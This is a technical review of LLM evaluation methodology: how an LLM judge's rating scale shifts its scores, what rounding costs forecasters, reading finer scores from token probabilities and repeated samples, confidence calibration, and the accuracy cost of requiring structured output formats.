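Many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' answers, and testers often give it a coarse scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), judges rated ten candidate solutions to each research-level maths problem in whole numbers from 1 to 10. A judge that rates each solution once will almost certainly give some of them the same score.

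Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested how changing only the scale affects a model's scores. GPT-5-mini wrote 2,284 answers to questions from six benchmarks, then graded its own answers on thirteen scales. Its instructions were to assess correctness, completeness and quality and return a single number between a stated minimum and maximum. Some scales were familiar, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 100, and others deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48 or −3.7 to 8.9. To compare scores across scales, the researchers converted each score to its position on its scale, with the minimum as 0 and the maximum as 100.

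The table gives average scores for six of the scales on MATH-500, a set of maths problems with known answers, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. The last column is the share of Arena-Hard answers whose score differs by more than 10 points from their score on the 0 to 5 scale.

| Scale | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard answers that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
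| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| −5 to 2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 23.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 28.8% |

The averages for the thirteen scales lie within four points of each other on MATH-500 but range from 88.3 to 98.0 on Arena-Hard. Across the six benchmarks and the twelve other scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the score on the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of that is probably noise, since a judge's scores can also vary when the scale stays the same. Differences of more than 10 points were more common on tasks that call for judgement (19.9% on average, with two further benchmarks added) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

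Odd scales such as 0.74 to 1.48 moved scores the most, but testers rarely use them. The four-point drop between the 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 scales on Arena-Hard matters more in practice because testers use both. Only 1.0% of answers moved by more than 20 points between those two scales, so at least about half of the drop must come from changes of 10 points or less. This is probably because a judge can deduct five points out of 100 for a small flaw but gives the same answer full marks out of 5. On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of answers the maximum score, so its scores can't distinguish among them.

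#### Why the judge gave 7.0 out of 7.2

Kim and colleagues then varied the ends of the scale to find out what causes the large shifts, this time comparing each scale with 0 to 100. A scale from 6 to 7 gave a disagreement rate of 16.0% at the 10-point threshold. Moving both ends up by 0.2, to 6.2 and 7.2, raised the rate to 81.5%.

The raw scores explain most of this. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, the judge gave 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers. It seems to have treated 7 as a natural top mark, but 7.0 is only 80% of the way from 6.2 to 7.2, so an excellent answer lost 20 points.

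An unusual maximum doesn't always have this effect. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the disagreement rate was only 12.1%. The judge most often gave 2.04, and many of its other scores were 2.00, which still converts to about 95. The 59.2% rate on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 is harder to explain, because the most common score was 4.6, which is not a round number. That score converts to 90, exactly 10 points below full marks, so rounding errors in the software could decide whether it counts as a disagreement. The rate at the 20-point threshold, 22.7%, may be a better guide.

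#### Two changes to the prompt

Kim and colleagues then tried two prompts to fix the problem. One listed every permitted score (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2). The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and values in between to partly correct answers. The table shows how often scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 scale.

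| Benchmark | Original prompt | List of permitted scores | Meaning of the maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining what the maximum score means reduced disagreement with the 0 to 5 scale in all 18 combinations of benchmark and scale tested. Listing the permitted scores reduced it in 17, usually by less, so uncertainty about which scores were allowed was not the judge's main difficulty. Neither prompt came close to eliminating the disagreement on open-ended requests, perhaps because "fully correct" means little when there is no reference solution. Agreement with the 0 to 5 scale is also not the same as accuracy, since that scale has its own faults.

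#### What survives a change of scale

Changing the grading scale affected models' scores much more than their ranking. Kim and colleagues had eight models answer MATH-500 and Arena-Hard and graded them on six scales. The 0.74 to 1.48 scale lowered the average Arena-Hard score by 9.8 points, but the order of the eight models never changed on either benchmark. A tester who uses one scale throughout can probably trust a ranking of clearly different models. The ranking is less reliable for two models a point apart, and a score on one scale is a poor guide to a score on another.

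The effect also varies a lot between judges. On science and competition maths questions, switching from the 0–5 scale to the 0.74–1.48 scale changed 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 94.0% for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Yet the Llama model would still score a random right answer above a random wrong one about 89% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 93% for GPT-5.4. A judge can therefore be reasonably good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still be bad at placing its scores on a scale.

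### What rounding costs human forecasters

The best evidence on how much accuracy is lost by using coarse numbers comes from human forecasters. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. Like models, the volunteers favored round numbers, with 49% of their forecasts at multiples of 10% and another 25% at other multiples of 5%.

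US intelligence analysts often express probability in words rather than numbers. To estimate how much information this loses, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin and recalculated the Brier score. Seven bins correspond to a set of terms from "remote" to "almost certain". Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. They calculated the percentage change in the score for each question and then averaged across questions, because repeated forecasts on one question are not independent.

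| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Loss with 7 bins | Loss with 3 bins | Loss with 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost far more accuracy than anyone else when their forecasts were rounded, but the average percentages exaggerate the loss. On an easy question, a superforecaster might say 99% and be right, for a Brier score of 0.0001. With seven bins, the forecast becomes about 93% and the score rises to 0.005, a 50-fold increase even though the absolute change is tiny. A few questions like this can dominate an average of percentages. On the median question, superforecasters lost 10.2% with seven bins and 54.7%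 with three, still several times the loss for all forecasters (1.2% and 7.3%).

The theory in the previous section predicts part of this pattern. If forecasts are spread evenly within seven bins, rounding should add about 0.0017 to the Brier score, or 1.1% of the overall average of 0.153. That is close to the observed median. With two bins, the theory predicts a loss of 14%, well below the observed median of 22.1%. Real forecasts aren't spread evenly, since 19% were exactly 0 or 100%, and wide bins pull these a long way towards the middle.

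The position of the values therefore matters as much as their number. Friedman and colleagues also tested the official US vocabulary of 2015, which has seven categories of unequal width, with the outer two covering only the lowest and highest 5% of the scale. With these categories, the superforecasters' average loss was 6.1% instead of 40.4%.

#### When rounding helps

Rounding can also improve forecasts. Among forecasts in the outermost of the seven equal bins (below about 14% or above about 86%), rounding improved the median question's Brier score by 0.5% and its logarithmic score by 7.5% across all forecasters. These forecasters were often overconfident, and rounding corrected some of that by moving their forecasts towards the middle. For superforecasters, the same change made the median Brier score 32.2% worse, because their extreme forecasts contained real information that was lost in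 rounding.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use before finer divisions stopped making a detectable difference. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, about the precision of forecasts in tenths. An otherwise average forecaster outside that group managed about four. These figures depend partly on how many forecasts someone made, because a small loss of accuracy is easier to detect in a long record.

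Forecasters who avoided multiples of 10% did not have significantly more usable bins than those who used them, after controlling for overall accuracy. Numeracy and education also made no significant difference, but an hour of training in probability did. So a forecaster who writes 63% doesn't necessarily know more than one who writes 60%, and we shouldn't assume that a model does.

### Whether models lose information by rounding

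None of the results above comes from rounding a language model's forecasts and rescoring them, so the human data are the closest evidence. They suggest that rounding slightly worsens or even improves a weak forecaster's score, but can make a very good forecaster's score much worse on questions with near-certain answers.

In theory, rounding to tenths adds about 0.0008 to a calibrated forecaster's Brier score. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, taking the median of five forecasts per question. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a Brier score of 0.135, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.154. The increase from rounding is only 0.6% of o3's score, and the gap between the two models is more than twenty times as large as that increase. Rounding to tenths is therefore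 very unlikely to explain why o3 beat GPT-4.1, or why o3 did not do better. It would matter more for a model as accurate as the superforecasters, particularly if that model avoided values near 0 and 1.

A direct test would take little work. A tester could round a model's forecasts from the nearest percent to the nearest 10% and compare the two Brier scores question by question. If the score barely changed, the extra digits carried little information and rounding would hide little of the model's ability.

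This rounding test covers only the digits the model wrote. Suppose a model writes 70% for two events that it would put at 66% and 74% if it answered more precisely. Rounding its answers further can't show whether it could distinguish the two events. To find out, the tester needs finer values from the same model, either from its token probabilities or from the spread of its answers to the same question asked many times.

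## Recovering finer scores from token probabilities and repeated samples

When a judge gives two answers the same rating, its token probabilities often favour one of them. In one study of two judges, the favoured answer was the better one about 70% of the time. For judges that rate answers one at a time, using these probabilities raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points without changing the model or the question. The method works less well when the judge reasons before rating. Several larger improvements come from training on labelled examples, which can add ability as well as reveal it.

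### Two answers that both get a 4

Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5 and gives these probabilities to each rating:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 25% | 50% | 15% | 3.7 |
| Answer B | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4.3 |

Under greedy decoding, the judge writes 4 for both, because 4 is the mode (the most probable rating) in each row. The mean weights every rating *k* by its probability *p<sub>k</sub>*:

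$$\bar r=\sum_k k\,p_k$$

This gives 3.7 for A and 4.3 for B, so the mean separates two answers that the printed number ties.

A tester who can't see the probabilities can sample several ratings of each answer and average them, but this takes many samples. The two answers' ratings have standard deviations of 0.84 and 0.64, so with *n* ratings of each answer, the gap of 0.6 has a standard error of about 1.06/√*n*. With three ratings per answer, the standard error is as large as the gap, and reducing it to less than half the gap takes 13.

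Token probabilities give the exact mean in a single pass. Many commercial interfaces hide them, but three of the studies below read them from GPT-4o, a closed model. The tester has to check how the model splits numbers into tokens. If it writes 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, the probability of the token "1" includes both the rating 1 and the rating 10. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

### How often the mean breaks a tie correctly

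Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and the mode of the judgment distribution on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Four LLM judges rated each answer from 1 to 9. A judge earned one point for rating the better answer higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for rating it lower. The table shows results for two of the judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, when they rated each answer separately and without writing any reasoning.

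| Judge | Accuracy with the mode | Accuracy with the mean | Pairs tied under the mode | Accuracy of the mean on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. A tie already earns half credit, so breaking ties in 17% of pairs with 72% accuracy should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4o gained 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. Where the printed ratings differed, the mean was about as accurate as the mode.

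A finer scale did not make the printed ratings more accurate. When the judges rated from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's printed ratings tied slightly more often (20% of pairs) and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama's ties fell to 24%, but its accuracy stayed at 72.0%. This fits the heaping described in the previous section, since a judge that mostly writes round numbers leaves much of a finer scale unused. The mean was also no more accurate on the 99-point scale than on the nine-point one.

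The mean did better in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, but it adds little when a strong judge sees both answers together. When GPT-4o had to name the better answer, using the mean raised its accuracy only from 89.7% to 90.5%, and even 89.7% is higher than the 88.0% from separate ratings. A tester who only needs to know which of two answers is better should probably ask a strong judge to compare them directly.

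### Common ties and unusable probabilities

Ties are more common on a five-point scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. Llama 70B rated the answer GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs, lower in 7.4%, and the same as the other answer in 42.5%. When it gave the two answers different ratings, it agreed with GPT-4 about 87% of the time.

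On a ten-point scale, the same judge tied 27.1% of pairs. Strict agreement rose by 11.1 points, and the share of pairs in the wrong order rose by 4.3 points. A finer scale can therefore improve the printed score when the original scale is very coarse. The reference judgments come from another model, so these figures do not show how well the judge agrees with people.

Girrbach and colleagues then tested two ways of turning the judges' probabilities into scores. In the first, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. In the second, they asked the judge whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The table gives average accuracy on ten sets of paired answers, with ties between printed ratings broken at random.

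| Judge | Printed rating | Weighted mean | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% |

The weighted mean raised three judges' scores by four to six points and lowered Qwen3 14B's. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, scored zero. Guessing would score about 50%, so a zero suggests a broken readout rather than a bad judge. Prometheus did not follow the instruction to reply with only a rating, so the probabilities at the position where the rating was expected contain no useful information about its answer.

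For Qwen3 14B, the information about answer quality was in the model's internal activations but not in the probabilities of its ratings. Girrbach and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, on those activations, and it reached 78% accuracy. Unlike the weighted mean, a probe learns from examples of good and bad answers, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the judge.

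The weighted mean helps more with ranking answers than with rating them on a scale. Across seven sets of human or GPT-4 ratings, the average correlation between Llama 3.3's scores and the reference was 0.61 for the printed rating and 0.60 for the weighted mean. But using the weighted mean to rank answers from 22 models to the same prompt raised Llama 3.3's correlation with a GPT-5-mini ranking from 0.30 to 0.45. This matters most to testers who use a judge to pick the best of many samples, because the judge can't choose among samples if it gives several of them the top score.

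### Consistency and accuracy

Ties also make a judge look inconsistent, because it may rate two answers equally and then prefer one in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a conflict, along with cases where the lower-rated answer wins or draws. Its method asks the judge for a rating on a 100-point scale, takes the probability-weighted mean of the possible ratings and converts it back to a five-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced conflicts from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%.

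Most of that reduction comes from the weighted mean. G-Eval, an earlier method that also weights ratings by their probabilities, reduced conflicts to 15.8%. Across the four judges in the main comparison, G-Eval achieved 74% to 95% of TrustJudge's reduction.

Conflicts can decrease without ratings becoming more accurate. Equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so breaking ties in either direction can reduce conflicts. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's rating was closer than the printed rating to a human-checked score about half the time (45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge).

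The evidence for using probabilities is stronger in direct comparisons. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so testers run each comparison in both orders and usually record a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds the probabilities from the two runs. If the judge gives answer A 90% in one order and 40% in the other, with the rest going to B, A wins 130 to 70. This raised agreement with human-checked results from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B.

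Those figures count a tie as wrong, so any method that avoids ties has an advantage. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave ties half credit and still found a large effect. When the judge could also declare a tie, adding the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

### When the judge reasons first

Asking a judge to explain its rating before giving it makes its token probabilities less useful. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, a brief explanation cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%, which brings the mean closer to the mode. Using the mean, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. When judges scored answers, leaving out the explanation made the mean more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Small judges often needed the explanation,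 however, when they had to name the better of two answers.

The loss of spread has a simple cause. The judge writes one line of reasoning, and by the time it reaches the rating that text has nearly settled the number. If *R* is the rating and *T* the reasoning text, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid T)]+\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[R\mid T])$$

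The token probabilities after one piece of reasoning reflect only the judge's uncertainty given that reasoning. Suppose half of a judge's possible explanations lead to a near-certain 3 and the other half to a near-certain 5. Any single run gives a confident 3 or a confident 5, although the average over runs is 4. To estimate that average, the tester has to sample the whole response, including the reasoning, several times. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this.

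Tchuindjo and Khattab found an extreme case in RM-R1-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason and then choose the better of two answers. To place its preferences on the −2 to 2 scale of the comparison task described earlier, they converted the probabilities of the two choices with

$$\hat y=4\cdot\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}-2$$

But after reasoning, the model almost always assigned more than 95% probability to its choice, which gives a value above 1.8 or below −1.8. The squared error of these values was 5.66 times the variance of the true scores, far worse than always predicting the average. The model also chose the better answer only 55.7% of the time, so the readout was not the only source of error.

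Repeated sampling may not help much either, since GPT-5 often repeats the same number in this comparison task, as the previous section described. Wang, Song and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and TrustJudge reduced its conflict rate from 58.8% to 49.3%. Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 29.7% before any correction, so the better readout closed only about a third of the gap between the two models.

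### MENTAT

Tchuindjo and Khattab developed a method called MENTAT that combines repeated sampling with training on a small set of items whose correct scores are known. It works as follows:

1. The model scores the labelled items using a basic prompt.
2. It then receives its results, with instructions to focus on the worst errors, and rewrites the prompt. This happens three times, and the software keeps the version that does best on a separate set of labelled items.
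3. The model scores each item three times with that prompt.
4. A small neural network with eight hidden units takes the three scores in order of size, along with their mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and produces the final score. The researchers train it on the labelled items.

The next table separates these steps, using the same normalised squared error as the previous section, where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. Each row uses 500 labelled items, except instruction following, which uses 1,000.

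| Task and model | Basic prompt | Revised prompt | Average of three | Trained combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating maths errors, GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Locating maths errors, GPT-4.1 | 1.59 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Comparing two answers, GPT-5 | 2.25 | 1.95 | 1.83 | 0.93 |
| Comparing two answers, GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 1.69 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Grading essays, GPT-5 | 1.31 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
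| Grading essays, GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following, gpt-oss-20b | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

Only the averaging step reads the same model more finely without using labels. It reduced the error in every row, by between 0.03 and 0.28. To estimate how far more samples could go, write the error with *m* independent samples as

$$\text{error}(m)=B+\frac{V}{m}$$

where *V* is the part that varies between samples and *B* is the part that remains however many the tester takes. If the revised-prompt column reflects one sample per item, GPT-4.1's maths errors of 1.29 and 1.01 give *V* = 0.42 and *B* = 0.87. For GPT-5, *B* is about 0.48. The trained combiner reached 0.76 and 0.42, lower than unlimited averaging could have achieved, so the labels must have contributed something.

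In some tasks, that contribution was mostly a correction to the scale, and the combiner did little to separate good answers from bad ones. The concordance correlation coefficient measures how well predictions follow the true scores and match their average and spread, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-5 compared two answers, the combiner cut the error from 1.83 to 0.93 but raised the coefficient only from 0.32 to 0.33. Moving every prediction closer to the average would have much the same effect, and an error of 0.93 is barely better than predicting the average every time.

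The maths task gives better evidence of headroom. GPT-5's coefficient rose from 0.66 with the basic prompt to 0.78 with the full method. Prompt revision and averaging alone brought it to 0.75, so most of the gain came without the combiner. In essay grading, prompt revision produced nearly all of GPT-5's improvement, probably because the new prompt described how the human graders used the scale.

### Stated confidence and the model's probabilities

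For questions with a right answer, a tester can ask the model how confident it is or estimate how likely it is to give that answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence was often better calibrated in chat models tuned on human feedback, although the estimated probability should be more informative if printed numbers hide detail. They could not see the token probabilities of most of these models, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as their estimate.

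The table gives expected calibration error on trivia and science questions. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so lower is better.

| Model | Trivia, sampled | Trivia, stated | Science, sampled | Science, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 |
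| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 |

Asking GPT-4 for four possible answers with a probability for each reduced its error on the science questions further, to 0.056. Human-feedback training seems a more likely cause of the poor sampling results than the coarseness of ten samples, since 20 samples gave GPT-3.5 no meaningful improvement. This training rewards a model for producing the preferred answer, which can push that answer's probability well above the chance that it is correct. Tian and colleagues found that it generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities.

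Sampling was still useful for separating likely right answers from likely wrong ones. After Tian and colleagues rescaled both measures with a single fitted parameter, sampled agreement had a better (lower) Brier score than stated confidence on the trivia questions for GPT-4 (0.077 against 0.084), Claude 1 (0.117 against 0.160) and Llama (0.156 against 0.186). Stated confidence did better for all three models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in every sample, so agreement between its answers is weak evidence that they are true.

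Overconfident token probabilities are less of a problem for judge ratings than for forecasts, where the number itself has to be accurate. They move the mean rating closer to the mode, but the mean can still put two answers in the right order.

#### Forecasts from token probabilities

Soru and Marshall (2025) took a weighted average of all the probabilities GPT-4o might have written for each forecast, in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*. Their system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also searched for news, gave the model recent trends and adjusted the forecasts using a separate set of events with known outcomes.

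The weighted average probably explains little of that gain. Rounding to tenths worsens the score by only about 0.0008, as shown earlier, while the improvement was 0.05. To produce that improvement alone, the weighted average would have to correct an error of about 22 percentage points on a typical forecast. A cleaner test would compare the weighted average with the printed number from the same run, before any adjustment.

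#### Training a model to state its confidence

The method proposed in *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the token probabilities during training. The model answers a question and then gives a confidence from 0 to 100%. If it gives probability *q<sub>i</sub>* to the confidence level *c<sub>i</sub>*, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

$$\sum_i q_i(y-c_i)^2=(y-\bar c)^2+\sum_i q_i(c_i-\bar c)^2$$

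where *c̄* is the mean of the distribution. The right-hand side is the Brier score of the mean plus the variance of the distribution. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to its true chance of being correct. Fully successful training would therefore remove the spread that makes the mean more informative than the printed number.

Li and colleagues trained three small open models on 2,000 questions and tested them on five datasets. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B. For Llama, the chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one (counting ties as half) also rose from 59% to 67%. Prompting the untrained Llama three times and averaging its stated confidences barely changed its calibration error or this chance.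 The errors in its stated confidence were therefore not just noise, and the improvement required information about which answers were correct.

Such a gain can also come from a different model than the one that wrote the answers. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to estimate confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Llama's estimates had an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so this improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o had a better estimate than the one it printed.

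## Experiments that change the output format and keep the question

Requiring a fixed answer format lowers most open models' scores on reasoning questions by a few percentage points and has almost no effect on some newer closed models. Scores drop much more when answers hit a length limit or when the format leaves no room for reasoning. Letting the model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovers most of the loss.

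Most of the experiments use JSON, a text format that puts each piece of information in a named field so software can find it. A JSON answer to the tap question might read `{"reason": "9 litres a day, and 9 / 24 = 0.375", "answer": 0.375}`. A schema lists the required fields and the type of value each accepts. The *format tax* is a model's accuracy with free-form answers minus its accuracy when the tester requires a format.

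### The first widely cited result

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provided the first widely cited evidence that requiring a structured format can lower a model's scores. The researchers gave five models the same questions and asked for answers in ordinary text or in a structured format such as JSON, varying the wording of each prompt. The table shows average scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the share of JSON answers that the software could not read.

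| Model | Ordinary text | JSON with a schema | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that parse failures are not the main cause of the losses, which fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27-point drop with almost no unreadable answers. But parse failures did cause most of Claude 3 Haiku's loss on this test. When the researchers had a model repair the broken syntax, Claude's score rose by 44.8 points, more than two thirds of what it had lost.

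Other results are harder to explain by parsing errors. One task asks the model to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on it fell from 70.1% to 28.0% when it had to answer in JSON, although the software could read almost every JSON answer.

The losses also depended on how much of the format the prompt specified. When the prompt specified JSON but listed no fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7%, close to their scores in ordinary text. When the prompt listed the fields, Claude 3 Haiku's score had a standard deviation of 23 points across different wordings of the prompt.

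On classification tasks, requiring a specific format could raise scores. Asked to choose one of 49 diseases for a patient, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in ordinary text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON and 84.9% when the provider's JSON mode guaranteed it. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers. The text score may also have been low partly because diagnoses were hard to extract from free text.

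### How constrained decoding works

A tester can ask for a format in the prompt and hope that the model complies. Constrained decoding guarantees compliance by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. The software sets the probability of the blocked tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1:

$$p_C(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[x_t\text{ is allowed}]}{\sum_{v\text{ allowed}}p(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

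Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the next token, *x<sub><t</sub>* is the text so far, and the indicator **1** equals 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for the others.

The mask checks only whether the text so far could still become a valid answer, so it can allow a token that leads to a wrong one. Suppose a schema requires a whole number for the tap question, and the model assigns 60% probability to 0.375 and 40% to 375, the same amount in millilitres. The mask allows the first token of 0.375, which is 0, because a whole number can start with 0. It then blocks the decimal point, and the number has to end there. In 60% of runs, the software therefore records 0, which fits the schema but is wrong.

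If the software instead generated complete answers and discarded those that broke the schema, it would return 375 nearly every time. This usually takes too much computation, but researchers have developed methods that approximate it, called grammar-aligned decoding.

A required format can therefore lower a score in two ways. Asking for the format in the prompt may change how the model works on the problem. Software that blocks output outside the format may then push the model towards text it would not otherwise have written. Comparing free-form answers with enforced JSON measures the combined effect.

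### What the request costs and what the blocking costs

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of constrained decoding. It tested ten models, six open and four closed, with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Three of the four tasks have right answers: MATH-500 (maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The fourth is open-ended writing. Each model answered freely, then with a request for the format, and then with the same request plus constrained decoding.

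On the three reasoning tasks, the open models were significantly less accurate than with free-form answers in 72 of 144 comparisons, and significantly more accurate in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split roughly evenly between gains and losses.

The table shows average accuracy on the reasoning tasks and the change in percentage points across formats. For the last two models, constrained decoding was available only for JSON.

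| Model | Free-form | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
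| Grok-4.1-fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Asking for a format accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 percentage points of accuracy that the open models lost. They averaged 61.5% with free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. These scores count a correct answer even if it breaks the required format, so parse failures explain little of the difference.

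On MATH-500, the measured tax still depended on the grader. It averaged 10.1 points with a rule-based grader, which often missed correct answers inside the format's markup, and 6.6 points with an LLM judge. Lee and colleagues used the 6.6-point figure.

Asking for a structured answer seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. The structured answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, whether the answer got longer or shorter.

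About 24% of right free-form answers turned wrong when the prompt asked for a format. That alone would have lowered the score by about 15 points, so wrong answers turning right must have raised it by about 11. The researchers sampled each answer once at a temperature of 1, and much of this change would probably also appear between two free-form runs. The net loss therefore measures the format's effect better than the number of right answers that turned wrong.

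The three newer closed models' scores barely fell when the prompt only asked for a format. These models are small and cheap, so avoiding a large loss doesn't require a flagship model. But GPT-5.4-nano did badly when the software enforced any format other than JSON. Its MATH-500 score fell by 59 points with enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

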